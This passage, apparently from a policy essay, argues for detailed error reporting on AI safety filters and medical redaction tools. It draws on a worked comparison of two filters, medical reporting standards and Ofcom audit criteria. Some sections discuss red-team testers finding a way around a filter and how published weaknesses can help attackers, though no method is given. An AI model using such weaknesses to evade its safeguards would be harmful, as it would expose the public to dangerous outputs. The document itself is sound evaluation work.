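| How reliable are the labels? | Agreement between labellers, and an expert's re-check of a random sample | That the gold standard is free of errors |
| How many flags are wrong? | False positive rate, and precision at a stated base rate | That precision on a balanced test will hold in real traffic |
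| What can a determined person do? | Success rate by number of attempts, with the testers' hours, skills and pay | That the rate for one attempt describes a persistent attacker |
| Do the layers fail together? | Share of one layer's misses that the next layer catches | That the combined miss rate is the product of the separate ones |
| How sure is the result? | 95% intervals, including an upper bound where testers saw no failures | That no observed failures means no failures |
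| How bad are the failures? | Misses at each level of severity, with a description of each of the worst | That all misses matter equally |
| When does the result expire? | Version tested, monitoring plan, and events that trigger a retest | That an old result covers an updated tool or a new attack |

Testers often check the labels by re-examining only the items on which the tool and the labels disagree, as Palacios and colleagues largely did in Houston. This misses any identifier that both the tool and the labellers overlooked. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration warns against this shortcut when comparing a new medical test with an imperfect older one. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's error rates by resolving the disagreements alone, and wants researchers to re-check at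 least some of the cases where the two tests agree. Human labels are imperfect in the same way, so the warning applies to them too.

After release, staff who review only flagged items will find false positives but no misses, so they also need to read a random sample of what the tool let through. For very rare harms, that sample will usually contain no failures, so the operator should also regularly write new harmful requests to test the filter. Reasons to retest include a software update, a new kind of document or user, and a newly published way around the filter.

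### Two filters that are both 95% accurate

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a filter for a public chatbot and advertise it as "95% accurate". An independent tester runs both filters on the same 10,000 requests. Of these, 8,000 are harmless, 1,000 are abusive, 500 seek help with fraud and 500 seek instructions for a weapon of mass destruction.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) |
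| Harmful requests caught | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,980 of 2,000 (99%) |
| Abusive requests missed (minor) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 0 of 1,000 |
| Fraud requests missed (serious) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 0 of 500 |
| Weapons requests missed (catastrophic) | 0 of 500 (upper bound 0.6%) | 20 of 500 (4%, interval 2.6% to 6.1%) |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 100 of 8,000 (1.25%) | 480 of 8,000 (6%) |
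| The same, for people writing in a second language | 40 of 800 (5%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Precision if one request in 1,000 is harmful | 5% | 1.6% |
| Missed requests that the chatbot then answered | 100 of 400, none about weapons | 15 of 20, all about weapons |
| Skilled testers seeking weapons instructions | No reliable method in 400 hours | After 6 hours, a method that worked on nine of ten questions |

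The precision figures assume that 90% of the harmful requests in real traffic are abusive, 9% concern fraud and 1% concern weapons.

The rest of the report is the same for both filters. Two people labelled every request separately and agreed on 97% of them. An expert then re-read a random 1,000 of the 8,000 requests labelled harmless and found two that were abusive. This suggests about 16 such errors in total, too few to change the results. The test used single requests in English, so it doesn't measure how the filters perform on long conversations or in other languages. Both results expire after a year, or earlier if the company updates the filter or someone publishes a new way around it.

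A buyer who compared recall instead of accuracy would choose Birch, but all of Birch's misses are weapons requests, the worst kind. The chatbot's own training does little to make up for them. The chatbot refuses 90% of weapons requests by itself, so if its failures were independent of the filter's, it would have answered about two of the 20 that Birch missed, but it answered 15.

If the chatbot receives 100 million requests a year, about 1,000 will be for weapons instructions. Birch would miss about 40, and the chatbot would answer about 30 of those, even if nobody used the six-hour method. The buyer should reject Birch. Alder is a reasonable candidate if the company reduces its false positives for people writing in a second language and the buyer finds another way to deal with abuse.

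Birch could instead be the better choice for a school homework helper built on a small model that lacks the knowledge to help with weapons. Abuse is then the main concern, and Alder would let through more than a third of it. Birch caught all of it, and its false positives might be tolerable if a teacher can quickly reverse them.

### What existing standards ask for

Medical researchers have reported tests roughly this way for years. FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends giving the full table of counts, each result as both a fraction and a percentage, 95% confidence intervals, and separate results for each test site and relevant group of patients. In one example, a test detected a condition in 44 of the 51 people who had it (86.3%, with an interval of 74.3% to 93.2%) and correctly cleared 168 of the 169 who did not (99.4%). The test's overall accuracy would be 96.4%, although it missed about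 one in seven people with the condition.

FDA also warns that a study overstates a test's accuracy if it includes only very healthy and very ill people. A safety benchmark that contains only blatant attacks and obviously innocent questions has the same fault. For unclear results, one option FDA suggests is to calculate everything twice, once with the unclear cases counted as positive and once as negative. This would also suit chatbot answers that are only partly harmful.

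Medical journals use a checklist called STARD. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items, including the table of counts, confidence intervals, how the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance. It covers how ill the patients were, but not how bad the errors were. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the checklist with 18 new or modified items, on subjects such as datasets and fairness.

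Health researchers who use language models have their own checklist, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025). Under it, researchers report the model's version, the dates of the oldest and newest text, the number of labellers and how well they agreed, the results after any update, and which data they used to develop their prompts. The researchers in the Houston study developed their prompts on the same notes they used for testing.

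Ofcom's illustrative audit questions cover much of the same ground, and describe what evidence would earn full marks:

- Several moderators from varied backgrounds have checked the labels.
- The developer has studied cases where errors are more common, and tested the tool on unfamiliar data.
- The developer has tracked performance over an extended period, preferably more than a year.
- The developer has simulated attacks on the tool and has clear criteria for retraining it.

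The only metric Ofcom requires is the false positive rate, and it lists the miss rate among the "other" metrics. This emphasis makes sense for tools that may scan private messages, but a tool that flags almost nothing also has a very low false positive rate. Ofcom asks for the procedure and results of simulated attacks, but not for the testers' skill or the hours they spent.

Ofcom left independent testing out of its scheme, but a developer would need independent verification of its performance results to get full marks on the main performance question. A developer without that verification could still pass, because the minimum score allows one weak answer among the five illustrative performance questions.

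Some of the model cards and system cards that AI developers publish cover both kinds of error. Anthropic, for example, reports how often Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. But public reporting on AI models is usually incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, though some of these settings may be in the original reports but absent from the databases the study used. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

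An error report also needs an argument that connects its numbers to a decision. Operators in some dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for Alder would have to explain why a weapons miss rate of up to 0.6% is acceptable. The operator has an interest in the conclusion, so someone else should check the argument for flaws.

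### Whether reporting rules change what people report

STARD's first version, from 2003, had a small effect. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 reported items per paper. The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists compulsory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 of the journal's papers from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of reported items rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29.

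That comparison alone can't show that the rule caused the gain. An earlier study by the same group, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, found that reporting also improved over the same years in *European Radiology*, which endorsed STARD but didn't require it.

| Item reported | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
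|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram of how patients moved through the study | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Table of counts | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| Methods for estimating accuracy | 67% | 59% | 29% | 60% |
| Where to find the full protocol | 59% | 67% | 10% | 29% |

*European Radiology* improved notably on these four items, so the table is biased in that journal's favor. Even so, the compulsory checklist seems to have made a clear difference only to the diagram, which an editor can spot at a glance. Only three of the 27 *Radiology* papers from 2019 included the table of counts, the only item from which readers can recalculate most of the others.

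A regulator that only publishes a checklist should therefore expect modest results. It would do better to require the four counts on the application form and reject any application that omits them. Complete reporting lets a reader find a test's faults, but it doesn't make the test good, and Stahl and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies themselves.

### Objections

Detailed reporting could be too expensive for small firms. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC estimated that an audit-only scheme would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million to run in its first year, and one with independent testing £1.2 million to £9.3 million. These figures exclude what applicants would spend. With 40 to 80 expected applicants, testing would add roughly £12,000 to £190,000 per applicant to the first-year cost of running the scheme.

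Much of that money would pay for secure systems to hold illegal images, and few other tests need such systems. Several items in the error report cost almost nothing, because any developer that has calculated an accuracy figure already has the counts, the matching rule and the version number. Adaptive testing and expert re-checks are expensive, so a regulator could require them only where a failure would be severe or irreversible.

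Publishing details can also help attackers. If a report shows that a filter is weak in one language, attackers learn which language to use. Anthropic described a related problem in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It had introduced safeguards that users could not see, then decided this was "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. It expected visible safeguards to be easier to get around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time. Secrecy has some value, but attackers can find many weaknesses by trying, whereas most buyers can't. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to restrict the details to certain readers, but not to leave them unmeasured.

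Developers may also learn to game each new measure. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Some of the items limit this because improving one can worsen another. For example, a developer can raise recall by flagging more, but that also raises the false positive rate. The severity table is easier to manipulate because a developer can improve it by reclassifying a serious miss as minor, so someone independent should grade at least a sample of the misses.

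More numbers can also create false precision. Yu and colleagues convert a failure rate into money, using a copyright test that GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. They multiply that rate by estimates of how common such requests are, how often copyright holders sue, the number of queries a year and the typical damages. The result is about $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform, and 100 to 1,000 times that with higher damages or a much larger platform. They present it as an illustration and give only the order of magnitude. An error report should do the same with such estimates and keep them separate from measured results. For instance, the estimate that Birch would miss 40 weapons requests a year depends on a guess about how many people ask.

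Some buyers will still want a single pass mark, with good reason. A small hospital may not employ a statistician, a company can hide a bad result deep in a long report, and a fixed limit is easier to enforce than a judgement. Ofcom's objections to a general limit are weaker when a regulator sets one for a particular use. The limit should then apply to the upper bound on the rate of the most severe misses, with a second limit on false positives. If the limit for weapons requests were one in 1,000, Alder would fail even though it missed none in 500 tests, because 500 tests are too few to show a rate that low. It would have to pass about 3,000 in a row, which would put the burden of thin evidence on the seller rather than the public.

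### Who should see what

Different readers need different parts of the report. Reuel and colleagues built their system with this in mind, and it shows the same evidence in one form for researchers and another for policymakers. For a safety filter or redaction tool, a regulator could divide the material like this:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Public | The four counts, intervals, broad severity classes, test conditions, what the test left out, version and expiry date |
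| Regulator, auditor and buyers under contract | Results for narrow categories, the worst failures, successful attack methods and thresholds |
| Independent tester | The tool itself, to run on test material the developer has never seen |

For a redaction tool, the worst failures contain real patients' details, so auditors should examine them inside the hospital's secure environment.

There is some precedent for dividing a report this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted risk report from August 2026. Readers of a redacted document can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds, so someone independent who has read the full version should state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would alter the conclusions.

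### When a measured rate is not enough

Some failures are so severe that no practical test could show they are rare enough. Alder missed none of the 500 weapons requests, but the upper bound on its miss rate, 0.6%, still allows six misses a year. Showing that it would miss fewer than one a decade would take about 30,000 tests without a miss, and even those would reveal little about a method invented next year. If one miss could lead to mass deaths, a regulator should require a safeguard that still works when the filter fails, and should not accept a measured rate as the main evidence of safety.

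One such safeguard is to limit who can use the system. Anthropic released a model for general use as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It released the same model to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. This limits how many people can use the model without those filters, but the general version still relies on them. A model that lacked the dangerous knowledge would offer better protection, if its developer could show that users cannot easily restore that knowledge.

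Publishing redacted patient notes raises the same problem, because nobody can take them back and attackers' tools keep improving. For highly sensitive notes, such as psychiatric records, a regulator should refuse open publication however high the tool's recall is. A hospital could instead let researchers read the notes in a secure environment, where a good measured rate can be enough, or publish only statistics protected by differential privacy.

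These safeguards also depend on assumptions that auditors need to check. For example, a secure environment doesn't protect patients if users can photograph the screen. If no design offers enough protection, the remaining option is to refuse release. Refusal has a definite downside, such as preventing research on a rare disease, while the harm it prevents is only possible. Regulators should therefore reserve it for failures that are both severe and irreversible.
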